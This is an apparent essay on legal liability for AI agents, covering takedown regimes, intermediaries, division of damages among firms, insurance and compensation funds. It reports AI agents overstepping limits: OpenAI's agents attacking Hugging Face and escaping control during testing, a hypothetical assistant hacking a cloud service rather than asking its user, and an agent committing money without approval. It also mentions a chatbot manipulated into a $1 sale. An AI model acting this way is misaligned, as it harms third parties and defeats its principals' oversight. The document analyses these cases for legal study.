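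The best evidence on real notices comes from Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's 2016 study *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that clearly didn't match the work allegedly infringed. The study did not measure how many of the questionable requests Google obeyed.

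In March 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed internet providers' liability for copyright infringement by their users. Record companies had sent the provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about its subscribers in roughly two years, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Cox kept serving many repeat infringers, and a jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is now liable only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, not if it merely knew about the infringement and continued the service.

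Two justices agreed with the result but objected that internet providers now have little reason to follow the 1998 rule. Their point applies to any conditional protection from liability, since a company has no reason to meet the conditions if it wouldn't be liable anyway.

### European duties that grow with size

The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 protects hosts from liability for any kind of illegal content if they don't know about it, or if they act quickly once they do. It also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything their customers store. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps these rules and adds tiered duties.

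Every host must offer a way to report illegal content and tell customers why it removed their content. Online platforms must also handle appeals and suspend people who frequently send baseless complaints, though small firms are exempt from most platform duties. Marketplaces that aren't small must collect sellers' names and contact details. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create for society and pay for independent audits.

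A company that neglects these duties can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it doesn't automatically lose its protection from lawsuits. In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first such fine, of €120 million, to the social network X. The fine shows regulators will enforce the duties, but there is much less evidence on whether users are safer.

### Why agents don't fit

All three models assume that one person creates something and another carries or stores it. American copyright law defines carrying most precisely. A network operator owes no damages for material it transmits if someone else starts the transmission and the operator doesn't choose the material or its recipients, or change its content. A broadband provider easily meets these conditions, but they exclude a booking agency's agent that picks a hotel, rewrites the traveller's request and drops the word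 "refundable".

Section 230 could still protect part of what an agent does. Its definition of a service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". If the traveller's agent repeated a hotel's false claim to have a swimming pool, the agent's deployer could argue that the hotel had provided the information. The deployer would have a much weaker argument if the agent ordered the wrong room, because the agent wrote the order itself.

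Early rulings on AI systems differ, but two went against the company that deployed the system. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google after its AI search summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. A post in Techdirt's *liability* archive reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own words, unlike a list of search results. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a similar Canadian decision from 2024, in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discount.

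In Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping agent, however, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal anti-hacking law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the agent took screenshots on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity, which returned instructions for navigating Amazon's website. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The ruling lifted a preliminary injunction but didn't decide the whole case. It left open contract and negligence claims, and the possibility of a different answer for more autonomous agents.

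These decisions are consistent because liability under one law depends on who made a statement, and under another on who entered a computer. But neither fact settles who is responsible when an agent makes a harmful choice nobody requested. ZwillGen quotes the Ninth Circuit's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for AI agents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to a post in Techdirt's *negligence* archive, charges under the anti-hacking law are unlikely, partly because the law requires intent and no person decided to break in.

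Removing an agent also does less good than removing content. Deleting a defamatory post stops people from reading it, but switching off an agent doesn't reverse the bookings it has already made.

### Six intermediaries

Suppose the hotel's agent confirms cancellations but keeps charging the guests. The table applies four questions to the companies and people whose services the agent uses.

| Intermediary | Does it know? | Can it prevent the harm? | Does it profit? | Can a victim find it? |
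|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | It may see the agent's messages, but not the guests' bank statements | It can cut off the hotel, unless the hotel runs a downloaded model | Yes, usually from each use | Usually |
| Host | Only after a complaint | It can switch off the server, along with anything else on it | It earns the same rent from a sound agent | Usually |
| Tool provider | It sees requests to its own tool | It can refuse requests or repair the tool | Sometimes, though many tools are free | Often not, if the publisher is anonymous |
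| Registry | From complaints and scans | It can delist the agent, but existing connections continue | Little, unless it sells prominent listings | Yes |
| Payment service | It sees disputed charges | It can block further charges | Yes, from each payment | Yes |
| Protocol maintainer | It may know of flaws in the specification, but not of this hotel | It can change the text, but not make the hotel update | Not directly, though an employer might | Yes, but maintainers may have little money |

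The case for imposing a duty here is strongest for the payment service, which can detect a pattern across many guests and stop the next charge. This would not help the driver, whose loss comes from a payment that was never made. He would do better to complain to the host.

Maintainers have the weakest connection to the harm. Making them pay for every misuse of MCP would be like making the IETF pay for every fraudulent email. But the people who maintain MCP also publish development kits and run a registry. Liability rules should therefore apply to each activity separately, so that a maintainer who is protected for writing a specification isn't also protected when it keeps listing a dangerous tool. Likewise, a company that supplies a model and also deploys an agent should have no protection for its role as deployer.

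Profit is of limited use as a test of liability. In the Cox case, an appeals court found that the company did not profit directly from infringement because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they downloaded. Most hosts could make the same argument. A draft from the Office of Senator Warner takes a simpler approach and removes Section 230's protection where a service accepted payment to make the speech available. Under a similar rule for agents, a registry could be liable for listings it was paid to promote.

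### For and against a conditional shield

Without a liability shield, small developers and volunteers might withdraw their tools. Suppose a programmer offers a free currency-conversion tool and faces a 1-in-200 chance each year of a lawsuit costing €100,000. The expected cost is €500 a year, and the tool earns nothing. An open-source licence can disclaim responsibility towards people who use the tool, but the driver never agreed to that licence. Large companies could bear the risk, so the ecosystem might end up with fewer independent tools and more private platforms.

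Immunity from liability can also be conditional. Haykel describes a "carrot" approach, in which companies receive immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Companies that don't fear lawsuits may be more open about their failures.

The main objection to shielding intermediaries from liability is that the protection can outlast the reason for it. Section 230's stated aims include promoting the development of internet services, and 30 years later it protects some of the world's largest companies. The harmed person bears the loss, although an intermediary could often spread it across many customers at little cost to each. If one booking in 10,000 caused a €40 loss that nobody else would repay, a payment service could cover all such losses by charging 0.4 cents per booking. Deployers might then become careless, unless the payment service could recover the money from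 those it identified as responsible.

The objection is strong enough to rule out permanent immunity, but not a limited shield. Hosts, registries and tool providers could be protected from liability for other people's agents as long as they act on valid notices and can name the customer responsible. A host that could not name its customer would take the customer's place as defendant, which would have given AOL a reason to keep better records. The protection should also expire, for example after five years, so that companies have to argue for renewal. Reform is much harder once an industry depends on the shield. The Washington Times (2026) reports experts' fears that changing Section 230 now could push platforms either to censor too much or to stop moderating.

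### Notice and disconnection

Under a takedown system for faulty agents similar to the one for copyright, a valid notice should identify the agent, describe what went wrong and when the agent acted, and include evidence such as a receipt. Each intermediary would need a public contact for notices, as copyright hosts do.

The intermediary then has to decide whether the agent is faulty. This is harder than comparing a song with a copy, because an agent may fail only on certain requests and its deployer may have updated it since. For the hotel's agent, the host or an independent tester could make ten bookings, cancel them and check for charges. Ten clean results would prove little if the fault were rare, since a fault that affects 5% of cancellations would go undetected about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599).

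Switching the agent off completely could do more damage than the fault, because guests might be unable to change valid bookings. A better first step would be to block new bookings and charges but let the agent keep answering questions and processing cancellations. If the fault is a billing error rather than active theft, the intermediary could give the hotel a day to reply. It should also preserve the agent's logs, since the hotel might otherwise delete them along with the agent.

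Copyright law's timetable for restoring material is too slow for a business that depends on its agent. If the hotel takes €5,000 a day in bookings through its agent, waiting ten business days, or two weeks, would cost it €70,000. The hotel should be able to reconnect as soon as a repaired version of the agent passes the test, and it needs a quick outside appeal, as it would against a registry. A dishonest deployer could escape the rule by switching hosts or registering under a new name, so intermediaries would need to share confirmed findings. They should not share unproven complaints, because one false notice could then disconnect the hotel everywhere.

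Rivals would have a reason to abuse the notice system just before a holiday weekend. Copyright law holds people liable for false notices only if they knowingly misrepresent the facts, which is hard to prove. Software can also produce thousands of plausible complaints at almost no cost. It would help to penalize careless notices and, as Europe does, to suspend people who repeatedly send baseless ones.

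A rival could even cause the fault and then report it truthfully. Haykel recounts how users manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a $70,000 vehicle for $1. Someone could trick the hotel's agent in the same way and submit the conversation as evidence. The tester needs to see the whole exchange and check whether ordinary requests produce the same failure. If only a deliberate attack produces it, the hotel should get time to repair the weakness, unless attackers are already using it against guests.

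Requiring a deposit from complainants would deter some false notices, but it would also deter the driver, who has already lost money. He should be able to trigger an investigation with a free complaint, but immediate disconnection should require stronger evidence or several independent complaints. Because one person can run many agents, independent complaints would have to come from different verified people or companies.

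## Dividing liability among many firms

Switching off a faulty agent prevents further losses but doesn't compensate anyone for the losses it has already caused. To get compensation, the injured person has to show that at least one firm is legally liable. If several are, a court also has to decide how much each one pays.

### What the injured person must prove

Lawmakers can choose among six main rules, and they can combine them.

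| Rule | What the injured person must prove | Effect on firms' care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm owed her a duty of care and didn't take reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable kind of loss | Firms take the precautions that courts expect, but have little reason to do more |
| Strict product liability | A product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Makers have reason to prevent defects even when their testing already meets the usual standard |
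| Vicarious liability | Someone acting for the firm, usually an employee, did wrong in the course of the work | Firms choose and supervise those people more carefully |
| Several liability | Each firm is liable, and for what share | Firms can ignore whether their partners could pay |
| Joint and several liability | The firm she sues is liable for the same loss as the others | Firms prefer partners that are careful and solvent |
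| Compensation fund | She suffered a loss that the fund covers | Little, unless careless firms pay more into the fund |

Several liability and joint and several liability matter only when more than one firm is liable, so either can accompany negligence or product liability.

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, so it is the obvious claim for a stranger such as the driver at Lisbon airport. But he would have to show that the hotel owed him a duty, that a reasonable hotel would have tested whether its agent forwards cancellations, and that the test would have saved his fare. Courts in many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses such as a lost fare.

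An agent's unpredictability does not necessarily protect a firm from liability. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, explains that generally only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not how it comes about. A company that deploys a trading agent might never imagine the agent stealing from other users' accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose people money. A firm has a stronger defence when its agent causes an entirely new type of harm.

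Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. In the United States, they can bring a claim against any firm in the supply chain, according to Gabison and Xian (2025) in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Services usually fall under negligence, which does require proof of carelessness. Software has features of both products and services, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. An agent's maker could therefore argue that the injured person must prove carelessness.

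Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs at work. It is hard to apply to an AI agent, which isn't a legal person and so can't commit a legal wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, reached this view in July 2026, though an employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly (Solicitors Journal summarises its statement). A client also isn't normally liable for an independent contractor's mistakes. But Gabison and Xian point out that a principal can be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent. If the traveller's agent hires an unknown service, the agent's deployer may have to explain why it let the agent choose without any checks.

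### Four firms and a $1,000,000 loss

In this invented case, a traveller with a severe nut allergy tells her agent about it. A booking agency's agent fails to pass the warning on. The hotel's booking software, from an outside supplier, accepts the reservation with the medical field blank. The hotel doesn't ask about allergies at check-in, and its caterer serves a dish without labelling it. The traveller suffers injuries that a court values at $1,000,000. The court finds the agency 40% responsible, the software supplier 30%, the hotel 20% and the caterer 10%, but the supplier is insolvent and can pay nothing.

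| Firm | Share | Pays under several liability | Finally bears under joint and several liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Booking agency | 40% | $400,000 | $571,429 |
| Software supplier (insolvent) | 30% | $0 | $0 |
| Hotel | 20% | $200,000 | $285,714 |
| Caterer | 10% | $100,000 | $142,857 |
| Traveller receives | | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under several liability each firm owes only its own share, so the traveller loses the supplier's $300,000. Under joint and several liability she can collect the whole sum from any solvent firm, which can then claim contributions from the others. They divide the missing $300,000 in proportion to their own shares, which add up to 70%. The agency therefore bears 40/70 of the total:

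$1,000,000 × 40/70 ≈ $571,429.

Joint and several liability can be harsh on a minor participant. The traveller could demand all $1,000,000 from the caterer, which would then have to pursue the agency for $571,429 and the hotel for $285,714. If the agency were abroad and never paid, the hotel and the caterer would have to split the loss two to one, leaving the caterer with $333,333, more than three times its share. But under several liability the loss falls on the traveller, who did nothing wrong and had no say in which software the hotel used.

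Some legal systems compromise. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as medical bills, but only several liability to non-economic losses such as pain. If $600,000 of the traveller's loss were economic and $400,000 were not, she would receive $600,000 plus 70% of $400,000, or $880,000. Some other American states apply joint and several liability only to firms above a certain share of the fault. With a threshold of 25%, the hotel and the caterer would pay only their combined share of $300,000, and the agency would pay the remaining $700,000. No firm would reach a threshold of 50%, so the traveller would again receive $700,000.

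#### How the division affects care

Suppose the agency could add a check that costs $30,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of this accident by five percentage points. The check would prevent losses averaging $50,000 a year (5% of $1,000,000), so it is worth having. But if the agency always paid 40% of the loss, it would save only $20,000 a year and wouldn't buy the check. Even if it paid $571,429 of the loss, it would save only about $28,600 a year, which is still less than the check costs.

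Dividing liability by fault can correct this. If the other three firms had taken reasonable care and the agency had skipped a worthwhile check, the agency alone would be negligent and would owe the whole $1,000,000. The check would then save the agency $50,000 a year. This works only if courts can find out which firm skipped which precaution.

Joint and several liability gives firms a further reason to avoid partners that can't pay. Before signing a contract, the hotel would ask whether its software supplier had insurance. In the open tier, where agents deal with strangers, a cautious deployer might have its agent refuse to use any service that lacked proof of insurance. That would protect people like the traveller, but also exclude many small developers and push business towards large platforms.

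### When nobody can establish the shares

The court in the example knew each firm's share. If the agency had kept no record of the warning, the traveller might have been able to prove only that it was lost somewhere between her agent and the meal she was served.

A court could split the loss equally, so that each of the four firms would owe $250,000. Under several liability, the traveller would receive $750,000. The agency would owe $150,000 less than its true share because the evidence was missing, so an equal split gives the firm most responsible for the loss a reason to hide evidence.

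Another answer is to make each firm prove that it didn't cause the harm. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and a pellet hit a companion in the eye. He couldn't prove which gun it came from. The state's Supreme Court held both hunters liable for the whole injury unless one could show that he hadn't caused it. Both hunters had been careless, so the rule suits a chain in which every firm was careless too. It is harder to justify if three of the four firms may have done everything right.

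English courts sometimes accept proof that a breach materially contributed to an injury, even if nobody can say by how much. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the UK taskforce's final statement expands on that test and on non-delegable duties, which a firm can't escape by giving the work to someone else. If an English court decided that the hotel had such a duty to protect its guests, the traveller could claim against the hotel without finding out whose software had failed.

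Courts can also hold missing evidence against whoever should have kept it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes this for agents' logs. If the agency controlled its logging system and kept no usable record, a court could infer that the record would have hurt its case, or require it to prove that the warning was intact when it left the agency's system. Firms would then not benefit from losing evidence. This could be unfair to a small caterer whose server failed, so courts would need to distinguish accidental gaps in the record from deliberate ones.

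### When every firm took reasonable care

IMDA's working group had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms, and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It tested negligence on a harder case, in which a woman tells her personal-assistant agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask before taking any high-impact action. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it to get them. The hack causes further downtime and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered asking her, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

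The group looked at what each party controlled. The model's developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts. The company that sold the assistant could have tested it and built in approval steps. The woman had added her own safeguard, and constantly monitoring the assistant would have defeated its purpose. The group accepted that all three parties might have taken reasonable care and the hack could still have happened. Under negligence law, the cloud company and its customers would then recover nothing.

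Some members replied that developers and users already know agents behave unpredictably, so they could be treated as having foreseen and accepted the risk. This argument helps victims, but if "something unexpected" counts as a foreseeable type of harm, foreseeability no longer limits liability.

Strict liability would compensate the victims without an argument over fault. The group considered letting them claim against any of a defined set of firms, such as the developer, the system's seller and the deployer. The law could name one firm to pay first and recover from the others afterwards, so that victims don't have to wait while experts argue about each firm's share. Choosing that firm is difficult because the seller is usually the easiest for a customer to find, but a start-up seller may have less money than the company that supplied its model.

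Some members objected that firms might withdraw from a market where one mistake could spread to thousands of strangers. They also feared that users would become careless, and that firms with good safeguards would get the same treatment as firms with none. The last point is only partly right, because firms with better safeguards would still have fewer accidents to pay for.

To keep the exposure manageable, the group discussed restricting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer sales, capping the amount, or limiting how many hops along the chain it extends. A hop limit is easy to apply but can exclude the people who most need protection. With a limit of one hop, the deployer of the Lisbon traveller's agent would be strictly liable to the hotel but not to the driver further along the chain.

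### The law at the end of 2026

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

Under AB 316, the agency in the allergy case couldn't defend itself by saying its agent had dropped the warning on its own. But the agency could argue that the hotel should have asked about allergies, and the hotel could blame the software supplier. The law lets firms blame each other in this way but has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

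The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, as Solicitors Journal explains. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. Courts can presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, or if the victim shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult.

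The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The allergic traveller could claim under it, but the driver could not, because his loss is purely financial. The directive also makes a manufacturer liable for components that it installed or agreed to. It is unclear how courts will apply this rule to an agent that chooses its partners while running, since no manufacturer selected them.

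A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped people with financial losses. It would have covered claims based on fault. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a firm's breach had caused an AI system's harmful output, and let them order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission said in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and later withdrew it. The driver would therefore depend on national law, which differs across the EU's 27 members.

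Singapore and the UK have so far relied on existing law. Most of IMDA's group thought that contract and negligence law could handle many cases, though proof would be difficult and expensive. The group's paper recommends no specific policy, and Singapore's strict product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI. The UK taskforce concluded that English law is largely adequate without a special regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The taskforce's statement isn't binding, and Solicitors Journal could find no court decision directly about harm from an AI agent.

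### California's suit against OpenAI

The most prominent lawsuit over agents does not raise the problem of dividing liability, because one firm ran all the agents. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

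OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and was responsible for monitoring them, so it can't pass a share of the blame to another deployer. The dispute is about whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate and its public statements accurate. The state is seeking court orders and penalties under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for damages.

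Evidence can be hard to get even from one defendant. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. A state can respond with subpoenas and a lawsuit. The allergic traveller wouldn't have the state's powers and would need records from four firms, possibly in four countries.

### New doctrine or better evidence?

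Legal scholars disagree about how much the law has to change. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted refinements. One would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which American courts usually impose strict liability. Herbosch also compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused to the uncertainty in medical malpractice cases where a patient might have died even with proper treatment.

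Some courts handle such medical cases by compensating the patient for a lost chance. In the allergy case, if a working medical field would have prevented the injury 60% of the time, the software supplier would owe 60% of $1,000,000, or $600,000. This approach handles uncertainty about whether one firm's failure mattered, but it works less well when several firms fail at once. Each of the four firms might have had a 60% chance of preventing the injury, and the four sums would then add up to $2,400,000. A court would still have to scale them down and divide the loss.

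Yao relies on existing doctrines too, but chooses among them by looking at the relationship between the person and the AI. A court would take the specific step that caused harm and ask four questions of the log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Was the step high-risk, for instance irreversible or harmful to others, and did the agent take it without confirmation?

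If a person controlled each step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies. If the person set the goal and the agent chose the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user isn't automatically liable for means she didn't control or approve, but the firm that built or deployed the agent may be liable. If a professional followed the AI's advice, liability depends on whether the interface made the AI's uncertainty clear and whether the professional checked the advice. If the agent drifted to a goal nobody gave it, the developer is strictly liable.

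In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The payment served his goal, but he had never approved it. The agent's developer or deployer could therefore be liable for letting it make the commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

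The framework separates users from companies quite well, but the contractor comparison is strained. Someone injured by a human contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent has no money, so Yao moves the liability to its developer or deployer, which contractor law by itself doesn't require. The framework also has no method for dividing $1,000,000 among four companies whose agents all served the traveller's goal. Yao acknowledges that logs will get more complicated when agents delegate to one another, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

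#### Should the law require traceability?

Srinivasan (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, 2026) argues that three existing doctrines fit such chains of agents badly. Rules about defective components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts, but an agent may choose which other agents to work with while it is running. Rules about employers assume that someone authorised the work, but a deployer may not know which other agents its agent is using. Rules for harm caused by several wrongdoers could work, but only if a court can see what each agent sent to the next.

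She therefore wants regulators to require a log entry at every handover between agents and a verifiable identity that connects each agent to its developer. She also wants legislators to say how to divide liability across companies. Her options are joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

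This is compatible with most of Herbosch's argument, because courts could keep existing doctrines and apply them to better records. The case for mandatory logging also depends on which liability rule applies. Under joint and several liability, a caterer that had paid the traveller $1,000,000 would need evidence to recover $857,143 from the agency and the hotel, so firms would have a commercial reason to keep records and insist that their partners did too. Under several liability, missing records mainly hurt the victim, so the case for a legal requirement is stronger.

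A logging requirement is useful under either rule, because the firm most at fault still gains if the logs disappear. But it would bind only firms that a regulator can reach, and people running agents on their own computers could ignore it. Even with a perfect log of what each agent did, the court would still have to decide what each firm should have done, and whether failing to ask a guest about allergies deserves 20% of the blame or 50%.

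The presumption against the coordinating agent's developer gives victims a clear starting point. In the allergy case, however, that developer could be the one that built the traveller's own agent, even though the agent passed on the warning correctly. The developer could rebut the presumption with a signed receipt from the agency, so the rule works much better if firms already exchange such receipts.

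### Why contracts don't bind strangers

Firms can divide liability among themselves in advance. Suppose the agency has promised to repay the hotel for losses that the agency's agent causes, up to $100,000. After paying its $285,714, the hotel could recover $100,000 from the agency. That would reduce the hotel's cost to $185,714 and raise the agency's to $671,429. The traveller would still receive $1,000,000, because the promise between the firms can't reduce what they owe her.

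Generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it or have duties under it. Otherwise the hotel and its caterer could sign away a guest's right to sue without asking her. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a law firm's warning that such agreements don't bind consumers or regulators. The rule can also hurt outsiders, because if the hotel promises the transport service €40 for every wasted journey, the driver usually can't claim the money.

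In some countries, including the UK and Singapore, a contract can give enforceable rights to someone who isn't a party to it, if it does so expressly. A booking marketplace's terms could therefore require every hotel to pay any driver whose trip the hotel's agent fails to cancel, and state that the driver may enforce that promise. The open tier would have no such terms unless the hotel and the transport service had agreed on them.

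Customers have contracts with the firms they deal with, but they rarely negotiate the terms. IMDA's group worried that each firm in a chain would disclaim responsibility to the next until the user carried all the risk. Laws against unfair terms limit this in some countries. A customer may also have to honour a bad deal that her agent made. In 2020, in *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's highest court upheld trades that simple programs had made at about 250 times the market rate, because the programmer on the winning side hadn't known of the mistake. It is uncertain whether courts would reason the same way about AI agents, whose programmers don't decide their responses in advance.

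### Insurance and compensation funds

Insurance addresses a firm's inability to pay more directly than any liability rule. If the software supplier had held a $300,000 policy that covered the claim, the traveller would have received the full $1,000,000 even under several liability, and the caterer would have paid only its own $100,000. Governments already require drivers to carry insurance so that victims are compensated even when the driver can't pay. They could also require it of deployers whose agents spend money or handle safety information, and payment services could check for it before an agent's first transaction.

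Insurers can also reward care. Yao suggests lower premiums for firms whose agents keep reliable logs and ask before taking high-risk steps. If premiums don't reflect care, an insured firm may become careless because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers have started selling policies specifically for AI, including one for small businesses that a Munich Re subsidiary introduced in March 2026.

Shared AI models make this insurance hard to price, because many customers can fail at once. If an insurer covers 1,000 hotels, and each has a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 loss, claims average $1 million a year. But if all the hotels rent the same model and it causes a loss at every hotel, the insurer could owe $100 million in a single year. A cautious insurer would cap its payments or exclude failures of the underlying model, which would leave victims unprotected in the worst year.

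A compensation fund could cover what liability and insurance leave unpaid. Suppose 100 accidents like the traveller's happen each year and each leaves $300,000 unpaid. The fund would need $30 million a year, or a levy of three cents on each of a billion agent bookings. The United States has run such a scheme for vaccine injuries since 1988. It charges 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, and claimants don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

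A fund suits cases where nobody was at fault and losses too small to be worth a lawsuit, like the driver's. But if every firm pays the same levy, careful firms pay for careless ones. The fund should be able to recover its payments from any solvent firm that turns out to be responsible, and charge deployers more if their agents cause repeated claims. It would also need to guard against fraud, because one person with a thousand agents could file a thousand false claims.
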